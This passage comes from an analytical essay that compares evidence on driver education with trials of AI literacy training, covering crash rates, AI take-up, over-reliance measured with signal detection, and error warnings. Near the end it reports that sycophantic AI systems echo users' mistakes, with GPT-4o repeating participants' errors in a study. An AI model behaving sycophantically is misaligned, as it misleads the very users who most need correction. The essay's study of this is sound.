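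Walshe and colleagues had no mileage data and could not separate the effect of training from the effect of driving restrictions that apply only to under-18s. Something besides a lack of training also seems to make Ohio's 18-year-old beginners unusually likely to crash, because drivers who started at 19 or 20 had almost never taken the training either, yet crashed 13 percent less than those who started at 18. Greater maturity may explain part of the difference, but the 18-year-olds may also include many who had waited to avoid the course.

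*Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untrained drivers among about 133,000 new drivers in Ohio. In their first year, 13 in every 10,000 trained drivers had a crash that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 60 in every 10,000 untrained drivers. The study then narrowed the comparison to people who had passed the road test at the first attempt, and to untrained drivers who had held a permit for a similar time. After adjustment for sex, neighbourhood income, urban location and distance from a driving school, trained drivers had about 70 percent lower odds of such a crash.

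The narrower comparison included 72,024 trained drivers but only 1,825 untrained ones. The published standard error implies that the untrained group had about eight severe crashes and that the true reduction could be from 36 to 86 percent. Dong and colleagues argue that their estimate is probably too low, because the untrained drivers were older and should have been safer. But the trained drivers faced limits on night driving and passengers until they turned 18, and the untrained drivers did not. Among trained drivers, those licensed at 16 had fewer severe crashes than those licensed at 17, who spent less time under the limits. Lessons cannot explain that difference, because both groups had taken them. Dong and colleagues concede that teenagers who trained early may also have been more safety-conscious.

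### How large a hidden difference would have to be

If crashes rise in proportion to miles, untrained drivers in Nebraska would have had to drive about 19 percent more than trained drivers to account for the whole first-year gap. The calculation for a trait such as recklessness is only slightly harder. Suppose that some drivers in each group are reckless, and that recklessness multiplies the chance of a crash by k. If the groups differ in no other way, then:

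untrained crash rate ÷ trained crash rate = (1 + (k − 1) × reckless share of untrained) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × reckless share of trained)

The table assumes that reckless drivers crash twice as often as others (k = 2) and make up 20 percent of the trained group. The first column uses each study's adjusted result, with Nebraska's odds converted into rates.

| Comparison | Untrained rate ÷ trained rate | Extra miles that would explain it | Reckless share of untrained that would explain it |
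|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, first year | 1.19 | 19% | 42% |
| Nebraska, second year | 1.12 | 12% | 34% |
| Ohio, licence at 18 against 16 | 1.23 | 23% | 48% |
| Ohio, licence at 18 against 17 | 1.06 | 6% | 28% |
| Ohio, severe crashes | 3.3 | 230% | No share is large enough |

The differences needed to explain the Nebraska result are substantial but believable, given that teenagers with logs were almost three times as likely to commit an alcohol offence. Miles and temperament could also each account for part of the gap. The estimate for severe crashes is much harder to attribute to temperament alone. A trait would have to far more than double the risk, or the licensing restrictions and the small number of crashes would have to explain part of the estimate.

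Other comparisons found less benefit from driver education. An Oregon study described by Williams and colleagues compared students who took a course with students who said they would have taken one if it had been available. This is a good way to find equally willing people, and the two groups did not differ significantly in crashes. In Tasmania, one study found slightly fewer crashes among graduates, but a second, with about 34,000 drivers and better matching, found no significant difference. According to Streetsblog USA's *Does Driver's Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025), state auditors in Georgia concluded that the state's teen programme was not producing safer drivers.

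Denmark is a better example for supporters of training. It introduced a demanding compulsory course in 1986, and crashes among the drivers affected fell by 35 percent, compared with 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54. Volunteer bias cannot explain the larger drop, because nobody could opt out, but other changes may have affected young drivers at the same time. The results from Denmark, Nebraska and Ohio strengthen the case for new trials like the one in Pennsylvania, but they do not outweigh the existing trials.

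### People who already know about AI

Many studies of AI literacy measure what people already know and compare it with how they use AI, without teaching them anything. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using a two-question quiz and questions about what they had heard and used.

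Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent of the time for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much, while a lot makes them discerning. But over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and these figures count switches towards both right and wrong advice. Someone who ignored all advice would therefore have looked discerning. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

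In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answer after 14 percent of recommendations, compared with 23 percent for the others. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made little difference to the others.

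This looks like selective reliance, which training may have helped produce, but the cadets were already much better at the task before they received any advice. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The others identified 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The cadets were also more often male, more often studied science or engineering, and took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

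Experiments like these randomize the advice people see, but not what they already know. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a machine-learning recommendation and some without. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices of treatment. This is experimental evidence about recommendations, because the same clinicians worked with and without them. Clinicians who are familiar with machine learning might differ from those who are not in age, speciality or skill, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of familiarity.

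Knowledge may also affect whether people want to use AI at all. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who knew less about AI were typically more interested in having it do tasks for them. They attribute this to less knowledgeable people's tendency to see AI as magical. If lessons made AI seem less magical, they might reduce use, which would be the opposite of what driver education did. But interest is not the same as use, and West Point's cadets only partly fit the pattern. They knew more about AI than the comparison group and were more worried about its dangers, but they were also more excited by it.

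These correlations don't show what would happen if someone taught the people who know least about AI. Many people who know a lot about AI chose to learn about it, perhaps because they are technically minded or sceptical, and such people might be careful with AI even if they had learned little. Being careful can also teach people about AI, as when someone checks a chatbot's references and finds that some are invented. A course can teach people the same facts without giving them the same temperament or experience.

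Even if the correlations were causal, they would not clearly favour short courses. A few hours of teaching will not turn a novice into an expert, but on Horowitz and Kahn's curve it might move someone from the bottom of the scale to the middle, where people switch to the AI's answer most often. An employer that wants to know what its own course does should compare volunteers who took it with people who signed up but did not get a place, rather than with the rest of its staff. It would be better still to assign the places by lottery.

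## Exposure: earlier licences and more use of AI

Whether training raises total harm depends partly on how many more people take up the activity because of it, and how much sooner they start. The DeKalb courses had only a small effect on who got a licence, but Williams and colleagues point out that the students all wanted one as soon as possible and would probably have hurried anyway. Evidence from elsewhere suggests courses can have a much larger effect on when teenagers start to drive.

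### Licences six to ten months sooner

In New Zealand, Wynne-Jones and Hurst drew lots within schools to decide which students aged 15 to 18 would attend the Automobile Association's course and which would learn to drive however they liked. The course had 12 hours in the classroom, 8 at the wheel and 8 in the car as an observer. Roberts and Kwan report that young men assigned to the course got their licences 111 days after joining the trial, compared with 300 days in the control group. For young women the figures were 105 and 415 days.

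The researchers followed the students for up to 18 months. In that time, 16 percent of those assigned to the course crashed, compared with 14.5 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. If the licensing figures are typical, trained students of both sexes held a licence for about 14 of the 18 months, untrained young men for about 8 and untrained young women for about 4. The trained students would then have had roughly twice as much licensed time in which to crash, so it is surprising that they were only about a tenth more likely to do so.

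This is the strongest evidence from the trials that driver education made teenagers safer drivers and that starting to drive earlier cancelled the gain, but the lessons may not have caused that gain. Teenagers who got a licence early because of a course may have had little reason to drive at first, and untrained students could also crash while practising.

### When courses become scarce or expensive

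Connecticut stopped funding high school driver education in 1976, and nine school systems dropped their courses. *Crash involvement of teenaged drivers when driver education is eliminated* (Robertson, 1980) compared these communities with others of similar size that used local money to keep the course. Far fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licences in the communities that dropped the course, and crashes involving that age group also fell. Williams and colleagues put the decline in licences at 73 percent, while Education Week (1981) gives a net reduction of 57 percent from the level expected if the courses had continued. The communities were not assigned at random, so those that dropped the course may have differed in other ways from those that kept it, but it is hard to think of a difference that would have reduced licences by more than half.

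*Driver Education and Fatal Crash Involvement of Teenaged Drivers* looks for the same pattern across 27 states. It estimates that without high school courses, about 80 percent of the 16- and 17-year-olds who got licences would have waited until at least 18. Driver education did not reduce fatal crashes per licensed driver, and the paper attributes at least 2,000 extra fatal crashes a year to the additional licences. That figure is less reliable than the Connecticut result, because states where teenagers especially need to drive may both license them early and offer them driver education at school.

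Later reviewers mostly agreed that earlier licences were the mechanism. Education Week (1999) reports that a Johns Hopkins team reviewed nine studies and linked the courses to earlier licences and therefore to more crashes. The Global Road Safety Partnership (2025) still warns that school programmes that include driver training often make road safety worse.

A course can also keep teenagers off the road. In 1993 Louisiana began requiring 15-year-olds to take a long course, costing several hundred dollars, to get a licence. Those who waited until they were 16 needed only a 6-hour course. According to Williams and colleagues, the number of 15-year-olds getting licences fell by about a third and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. That rise works out to 20 to 33 percent, because 80 to 89 percent of the crashes were divided among about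 67 percent of the drivers.

The cost and hours of the course probably put off teenagers who would have driven little, while those who needed or badly wanted to drive took it anyway. The course itself probably did not make anyone drive worse. An evaluator who looked only at licensed drivers would have concluded that the requirement was harmful, but it prevented crashes by discouraging 15-year-olds from driving at all. A fee without lessons might have prevented as many crashes.

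Quebec's compulsory training seems to have had the opposite effect, leading people to get licences earlier. The province already required training for 16- and 17-year-olds, and in the 1980s it extended the requirement to older beginners. Before that, teenagers could avoid the course by waiting until 18, and 30 to 40 percent of new drivers had not taken one. After the change, they had less to gain by waiting. Williams and colleagues report that the evaluators found signs of a marginal safety benefit, which earlier licensing offset. Whether a course brings people onto the road sooner therefore depends on whether it makes starting early harder than waiting, as in Louisiana, or removes a reason to wait, as in Quebec.

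Some of the crashes that a delay prevents will happen later instead. After states introduced graduated licensing, fatal crashes fell among new drivers under 18 but rose among 18- and 19-year-olds, according to the University of Maryland Carey School of Law. The Connecticut and Louisiana results cover only crashes at ages 15, 16 or 17, so they may overstate how much a delay reduces crashes over a lifetime. Older beginners are more mature, though, which should help them somewhat.

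### Is the mobility worth the crashes?

Some defenders of driver education reply that it is unfair to blame the courses for these crashes, because society has decided that teenagers may drive at a certain age, the courses help them do so, and any group of drivers will have some crashes. They see an earlier licence as a benefit, since it lets teenagers get to jobs, classes and friends and saves their parents a lot of driving.

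Mayhew and Simpson answered in 1996 that nobody had made this trade of safety for mobility. Legislatures had allowed graduates to drive because they expected the courses to reduce the risk. They had not required driver education, Mayhew and Simpson wrote, "to provide youth with an easy access to driving". Mayhew and Simpson thought the critical question was whether society would accept the loss of safety in return for the mobility. Williams and colleagues consider the trade dubious without valid evidence that the courses themselves make driving safer.

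Mayhew and Simpson have the stronger argument, but the reply has some merit. It could justify offering the courses to help teenagers get around, but not as a safety measure. A legislature might reasonably decide that the mobility is worth a small extra risk, provided it also counts the risk to other people. Education Week reported in 1981 that crashes with 16- and 17-year-old drivers also killed many 14- and 15-year-olds.

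The AI equivalent of mobility is productive use. Most trials of AI training measure productive use rather than harm, but they also record how many people use AI, which is evidence about exposure.

### Ten minutes of training for law students

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting examination, in which they had to identify the legal problems in a set of facts. The students were randomly assigned to work without AI, to have optional access to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or to have the same access after about ten minutes of training. Of the students with access, 26 percent of those without training used the model, compared with 41 percent of those with training.

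OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, gives the exact rates as 26.32 and 41.38 percent, which would fit 15 of 57 students and 24 of 58. Chen and Bao report that the increase is significant. But if those counts are right, the increase is about nine users, and a simple comparison of the two groups would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

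OwnYourAI reports average grades of 2.29 for students without AI, 2.25 for students with AI access but no training, and 2.52 for students with both. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than students who had access without training, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 3 percent of the time if training had no effect). Access without training did not improve grades, and students who had it wrote shorter answers than students without AI.

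Training could have raised grades by persuading more students to use the model, or by helping those who would have used it anyway to use it better. To separate these two effects, Chen and Bao used principal stratification, a method that groups people by what they would do under each condition. If training put nobody off using the model, about 26 percent of the students would use it with or without training, 15 percent would use it only if trained, and 59 percent would not use it either way. Nobody can tell exactly who belongs to which group, because each student experienced only one condition. But the sizes of the groups and the grades in each condition limit how large the effects on each group could be.

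The best estimates suggest that the gain came mainly from wider use, and less from better use by students who would have used the model anyway, but the confidence intervals are wide. If the whole gain of 0.27 points came from the 15 percent of students who used the model only because of the training, those students must have gained an average of about 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. Ten minutes of training and some help from a chatbot are unlikely to have had such a large effect. The training probably helped some of the other students too, or chance inflated the measured gain.

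The trial did not measure harm. A low grade can reflect omissions as well as errors, and neither harmed a client. PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity*, an AI-generated summary of a revised version of the paper, mentions that access to AI without training led to more errors and that training reversed this. If that is accurate, it is more relevant to safety than the grades.

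### Take-up at work

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Without encouragement from their employer, 47 percent of typical workers had used a chatbot for work and 8 percent used one daily. With encouragement, the figures were 83 and 21 percent. The gap in take-up between men and women was 11.9 percentage points without encouragement and 5 points with it, and training was particularly effective at narrowing the gap.

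Many employers also provided customised chatbots, and only 30 percent of all workers had received any training, so most of the difference between 47 and 83 percent may have had other causes. Training still seems to explain part of it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that Danish workers who had not taken up ChatGPT most often mentioned a need for training as the obstacle.

Employers did not decide at random whether to encourage chatbot use, either. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation. Their results held when they also controlled for the firm's size, age and productivity and for each worker's tasks, and when they used co-workers' reports of the employer's policy. Even so, people who are keen on AI may seek out employers who are also keen on it.

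A randomised trial in Pakistan avoids this problem. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Most got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani case law and statutes, and six 90-minute lectures on using it. A second group got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and a third got only the general course. Judges who attended the targeted lectures sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot and the general course. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to call themselves frequent users of generative AI than judges in the third group, 55 percent of whom did so.

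The targeted lectures warned about invented citations and had judges practise checking the chatbot's sources, yet use still grew enormously. The lectures also shifted the mix of requests towards improving or summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is more likely and checking takes longer. So although exposure rose, the average use probably became less risky.

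Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts resolved more cases in districts where more judges had attended the targeted lectures. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of such judges was associated with 6.3 percent more resolved cases, while appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that faster work did not mean worse decisions. That is reasonable, but litigants do not appeal every wrong decision, and the comparison between districts covers only one year after the lectures. With 6 percent more decisions and almost the same appeal rate, the total number of appeals would also rise by 5 or 6 percent.

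### How much safer each use would have to be

Suppose that only AI use causes harm and that everyone who uses AI uses it equally often. Total harm is then proportional to the share of people who use AI times the harm per use. If training raises that share from 26 to 41 percent, as it did among Chen and Bao's students, total harm stays level only if harm per use falls to 26/41 of its earlier level, or 63 percent. That is a fall of about 37 percent. In general:

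required fall in harm per use = 1 − (use before ÷ use after)

The table applies this to the other studies. "Before" refers to the law students without training, the Danish workers without encouragement, and the judges with only the general course.

| Measure of use | Before | After | Required fall in harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students who used AI in the exam | 26% | 41% | 37% |
| Danish workers who had used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% | 43% |
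| Danish workers who used one daily | 8% | 21% | 62% |
| Pakistani judges who called themselves frequent users | 55% | 68% | 19% |
| JudgeGPT prompts per judge | 25 | 212 | 88% |

Even the reduction in crashes that NHTSA had hoped for in DeKalb would miss the target in every row of the table. The Danish rows overstate what training alone would require, because encouragement included much more than lessons. The last row is also extreme, because a judge who sends eight times as many prompts probably doesn't act on eight times as many answers, and many of the extra prompts only asked for help with wording.

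### Compared with unaided work

All of these targets rest on the assumption that people do no harm when they are not using AI. The equivalent assumption is roughly true for driving, since someone who does not drive can be hurt as a passenger but cannot crash as a driver. It is false for most work. A law student without a chatbot still has to answer the exam question, and an accountant who never uses AI still makes mistakes. The relevant measure is how much harm comes from work done with AI relative to the same work done unaided.

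Let a be the average harm from a task done with AI before training, and b the average harm from the same kind of task done without it. If people do the same number of tasks either way, average harm per task is:

share of tasks done with AI × a + share done without AI × b

Training that raises the share done with AI then leaves total harm level if:

required fall in harm per AI task = (1 − use before ÷ use after) × (1 − b ÷ a)

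When b is zero, as in driving, the law students' figures again give a required fall of 37 percent. If unaided work does half as much harm as work with AI, the required fall is 18 percent, and if the two are equally harmful, no fall is needed. If unaided work is more harmful, wider use of AI reduces total harm even when training teaches nobody to check anything.

Which of these cases applies depends on the task and the model. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law students exams with and without GPT-4, then the best model available. GPT-4 significantly improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions, and its effect depended heavily on the student's initial skill.

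More recent tools have done much better. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial of about 100 University of Minnesota students in which using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. The tasks were more structured than much real legal work. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) adds that AI is less effective, and potentially counterproductive, when it replaces careful reasoning altogether.

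Chen and Bao's trial is especially useful here because it included students who worked without AI. By OwnYourAI's figures, trained students scored 0.23 grade points higher than this group, while students who had AI but no training scored 0.04 points lower. Among these students, training led to more use of AI and, if anything, to better work than they would have done unaided. With groups this small, the 0.23-point difference could be due to chance.

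However, better work on average does not guarantee less harm. A memo written with AI may be clearer and more thorough than one written without it, but still cite a case that does not exist, an error few people would make on their own. If such errors are rare but serious, a could exceed b even though the typical memo improved. A trial would have to count serious errors in work done with and without AI, because an average grade could hide them.

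People also don't always do the same number of tasks with AI as without it. Someone who would have paid a lawyer to draft a contract, or had no contract, may draft one with a chatbot instead. The right baseline is then the lawyer's work or no contract. If there would have been no contract, the comparison with driving holds quite well, since the contract is an extra task. The additional decisions in Pakistan's courts are harder to classify. Some will be wrong, but without them more litigants would have been left waiting, which is also a harm.

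### Where nearly everyone already uses AI

So many people now use AI that training may add few new users. Thomson Reuters' *Law Student Pulse Survey 2026* (2026), which covered more than 1,800 law students in April 2026, found that 57 percent were frequent users of AI. That figure is not directly comparable with the 26 percent in Chen and Bao's trial, who used AI in one particular exam. OpenAI reports that more than 70 percent of employees with ChatGPT Enterprise at the Spanish bank BBVA use it every week.

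If 70 percent of people already use AI, training could increase the number of users by at most 43 percent. Even if unaided work were harmless, harm per use would then have to fall by at most 30 percent to offset the increase. If 90 percent already use it, the required fall would be at most 10 percent. Many people who don't yet use AI will eventually start without training. For them, as for the teenagers in New Zealand, a course may mainly lead them to start earlier, which adds only the harm done in the meantime. People who start later may also start with a better model.

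The amount each person uses AI has no such ceiling. Even among the Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, only 21 percent used one daily. In Pakistan, training raised frequent use among judges, many of whom already used AI frequently. Training can also lead experienced users to riskier work, for instance by introducing them to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own.

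*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) describes a trial designed to measure this kind of growth. The plan was to assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to short training sessions, encouraging emails, both or neither, with a particular focus on "laggards", employees who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and the secondary outcomes include the use of agents. The trial could provide excellent evidence on whether training increases exposure, but almost none on whether the extra use does damage, because none of the listed outcomes counts errors or losses.

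The benefits of training may also shrink as AI use spreads. In a two-year law school experiment in *Generative AI in Legal Education*, structured training gave students a clear advantage in the first year, but a smaller one in the second, when more of them were already familiar with AI. This would make sense if training helps largely by getting people started, as Chen and Bao's estimates suggest. Once everyone has started, training can reduce harm only by helping existing users choose tasks better or catch more errors. Chen and Bao found little sign that training made existing users more effective, but with perhaps 15 such students in each group, they could easily have missed an effect.

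## Telling wrong AI answers from right ones

Training can make each use of AI safer by helping people notice wrong answers. To test whether a course does this, researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. If they count only the wrong answers people accept, a course that merely makes people suspicious can look successful. Someone who rejects everything an AI system produces would get a perfect score on that measure, while getting no benefit from the system's right answers.

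### Discrimination and distrust

Experimenters usually measure over-reliance as the percentage of wrong AI answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the percentage of right ones that they reject. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), many studies have instead measured how often people accept an AI system's advice or switch to it from their own answer. These figures, like those in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, cannot show whether people rely on AI at the right times, with both over-reliance and under-reliance low.

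Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns the two percentages into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. Suppose that each AI answer leaves the user with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but there is some overlap, since some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. The user accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this model to people who take advice from AI. It has two quantities:

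d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. Discrimination, d′, is the gap between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The threshold, c, is negative for people who accept answers readily and positive for people who tend to reject them. The table uses invented numbers to show how two courses could change the same group of users.

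| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After a course that adds only distrust | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After a course that improves only discrimination | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Both courses reduce over-reliance, but the course that makes users distrustful reduces it more. On a test with only wrong AI answers, distrustful users would therefore score higher than users who can tell wrong answers from right ones, even though the distrustful users reject half of all right answers.

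More distrust is sometimes what people need. The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) ÷ (share right × cost of rejecting a right answer)]

If half the answers are wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is zero. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1 is about −2.2, which means accepting more than 95 percent of both right and wrong answers. If, at that same error rate, accepting a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best c is zero again. So a lawyer checking citations should be much more suspicious than someone asking for a recipe.

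People can easily be too suspicious of AI answers. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When people initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6.

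In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person about 34 times, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have got 21 right by always switching to the AI's answer, so a course that only made them trust the AI less would have made them less accurate. But most of these systems gave only a verdict or a probability, and people may be less suspicious of a chatbot that explains its answers fluently.

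The same distinction applies to which questions people ask an AI system. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues report a randomised trial of a short animation and a set of images, with 592 Australian adults in the analysis. To draw this distinction, they asked separately whether people would put lower-risk and higher-risk health questions to ChatGPT. General distrust would reduce both, while better judgement would mainly reduce the higher-risk questions.

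### A text that mostly added doubt

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school in October 2024. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, showed screenshots of its hallucinations and offered tips for using it. The other 17 read only the general introduction, which took 0.9 minutes.

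Each student was then given eight maths puzzles meant for 13- and 14-year-olds, each with a solution from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Students who didn't use a solution chose from four other answers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 48.7% | 55.9% |
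| Under-reliance | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

Students who read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions and rejected nearly twice as many right ones. They were more reluctant to accept solutions and, if anything, worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. This would be expected if students learned from the text that ChatGPT makes mistakes but did not get better at finding them.

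But the study had too few students to show that the training failed. The 95 percent interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so it includes a large benefit. The rise in under-reliance is statistically significant but could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. The fall in d′ is only about as large as its standard error, on a rough calculation that treats the two rates as independent. A trial like this would need about 140 students in each group to reliably detect a 10-point fall in over-reliance.

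General distrust is still a good explanation for Puppart and Aru's result. They doubt it because distrust should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the true fall could have been much larger. If the text had only raised the students' threshold for accepting answers and left d′ at 0.73, over-reliance would have dropped by about 21 points, which is within the interval.

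The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. This is understandable, but it breaks the randomisation, because nobody in the other group could be excluded for the same reason. Students who skim a text probably also rush through puzzles, so excluding them likely made the training look better than it was.

Students also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong solutions and then chose the correct answer 22 times (32 percent), compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. This suggests that extra thought made them more doubtful without helping them much to see which solutions were wrong.

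In the four-factor formula for harm, over-reliance is the chance that a user misses an error. If ChatGPT were wrong on 10 puzzles in 100, students with the introduction would accept about 5.6 of the wrong solutions and students with the full text about 4.9. The full text would bring this small improvement but also lead students to reject 16 more right solutions. If students solved the rejected puzzles themselves and succeeded 32 percent of the time, they would end up with about 31 wrong answers in 100 with the full text, compared with about 20 with the introduction. Newer models rarely fail on puzzles this easy, so distrust would now do even more harm on this task. The full text would be more useful for people who can do the task well themselves, or where accepting an error does far more harm than extra work.

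### Warnings work better when checking is easy

Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which would mean people got better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Both experiments came before research on chatbots like ChatGPT was common, and people may trust a simulated adviser differently than a real chatbot.

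Chiang and Yin's warning gave people a clue about when the AI was likely to be wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives no such clue, since it applies equally to every answer. It can raise people's threshold for accepting answers, but it can help them tell wrong answers from right ones only if it prompts them to check and they learn something from checking. The Estonian students had to solve a hard puzzle to check a solution.

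Checking was much easier in the three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture of a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI system labelled the first 60 samples and got 10 wrong, the ones with one particular 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

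In the first experiment, 175 students used an AI's recommendations. Some were told that 20 percent of them were wrong, some that 80 percent were correct, and the rest were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. In the second, with 198 adults recruited online, half read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 adults, some of whom read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The table compares participants' errors on the samples that the AI got wrong with their errors on equally mixed samples that it got right.

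| Error rates | AI on, AI wrong | AI on, AI right | AI off, samples it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
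| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |

In the first two experiments, people who had been warned made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and hardly any more errors when it was right. The warning seems to have helped them tell wrong answers from right ones rather than made them distrust the AI in general. However, when the AI was right, participants could see that for themselves, so distrust could do little harm. It could do much more harm when a chatbot answers a question about an unfamiliar subject.

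In the third experiment, the same general warning reduced errors only from 35 to 32 percent while the AI was on, a difference that could easily be chance. Roughly pooling the second and third experiments gives a fall of about 9 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 16, so the warning probably helps a little. But participants who worked without AI made errors on only 4 percent of the samples that the AI got wrong for everyone else. Even with a warning, people who followed the AI made many mistakes they would have avoided by looking at the picture.

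The third experiment provides only weak support for Vicente and Matute's further conclusion that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. The unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The first experiment does not establish that "20% wrong" is a better warning than "80% correct", because the difference between those two groups was not significant.

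Participants mostly knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81 percent of those without a warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at 19 percent, close to the true 17 percent. They still made errors on more than a third of the samples the AI got wrong. Evidently, people can know how often an AI system is wrong without recognising when it is wrong. In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing about accuracy made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. An AI system that is usually right may make people less careful over time.

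Doctors and patients often cannot check an answer so easily. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such warnings in a randomised trial of clinical decision-making and concluded that they do not work.

### Answers that repeat the user's mistakes

People often judge an answer partly by whether it agrees with what they already think. A sycophantic AI system tends to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, so its wrong answers look especially convincing to the people who most need correcting.

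Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether teaching could help. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. People who started with worse rankings received worse advice. The more of their mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

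After two of these tasks, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 32 randomly chosen participants watched a second video on how to avoid sycophancy, for instance by keeping their own assumptions out of their prompts and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 watched a video with general advice on writing prompts. Everyone then did two more tasks.

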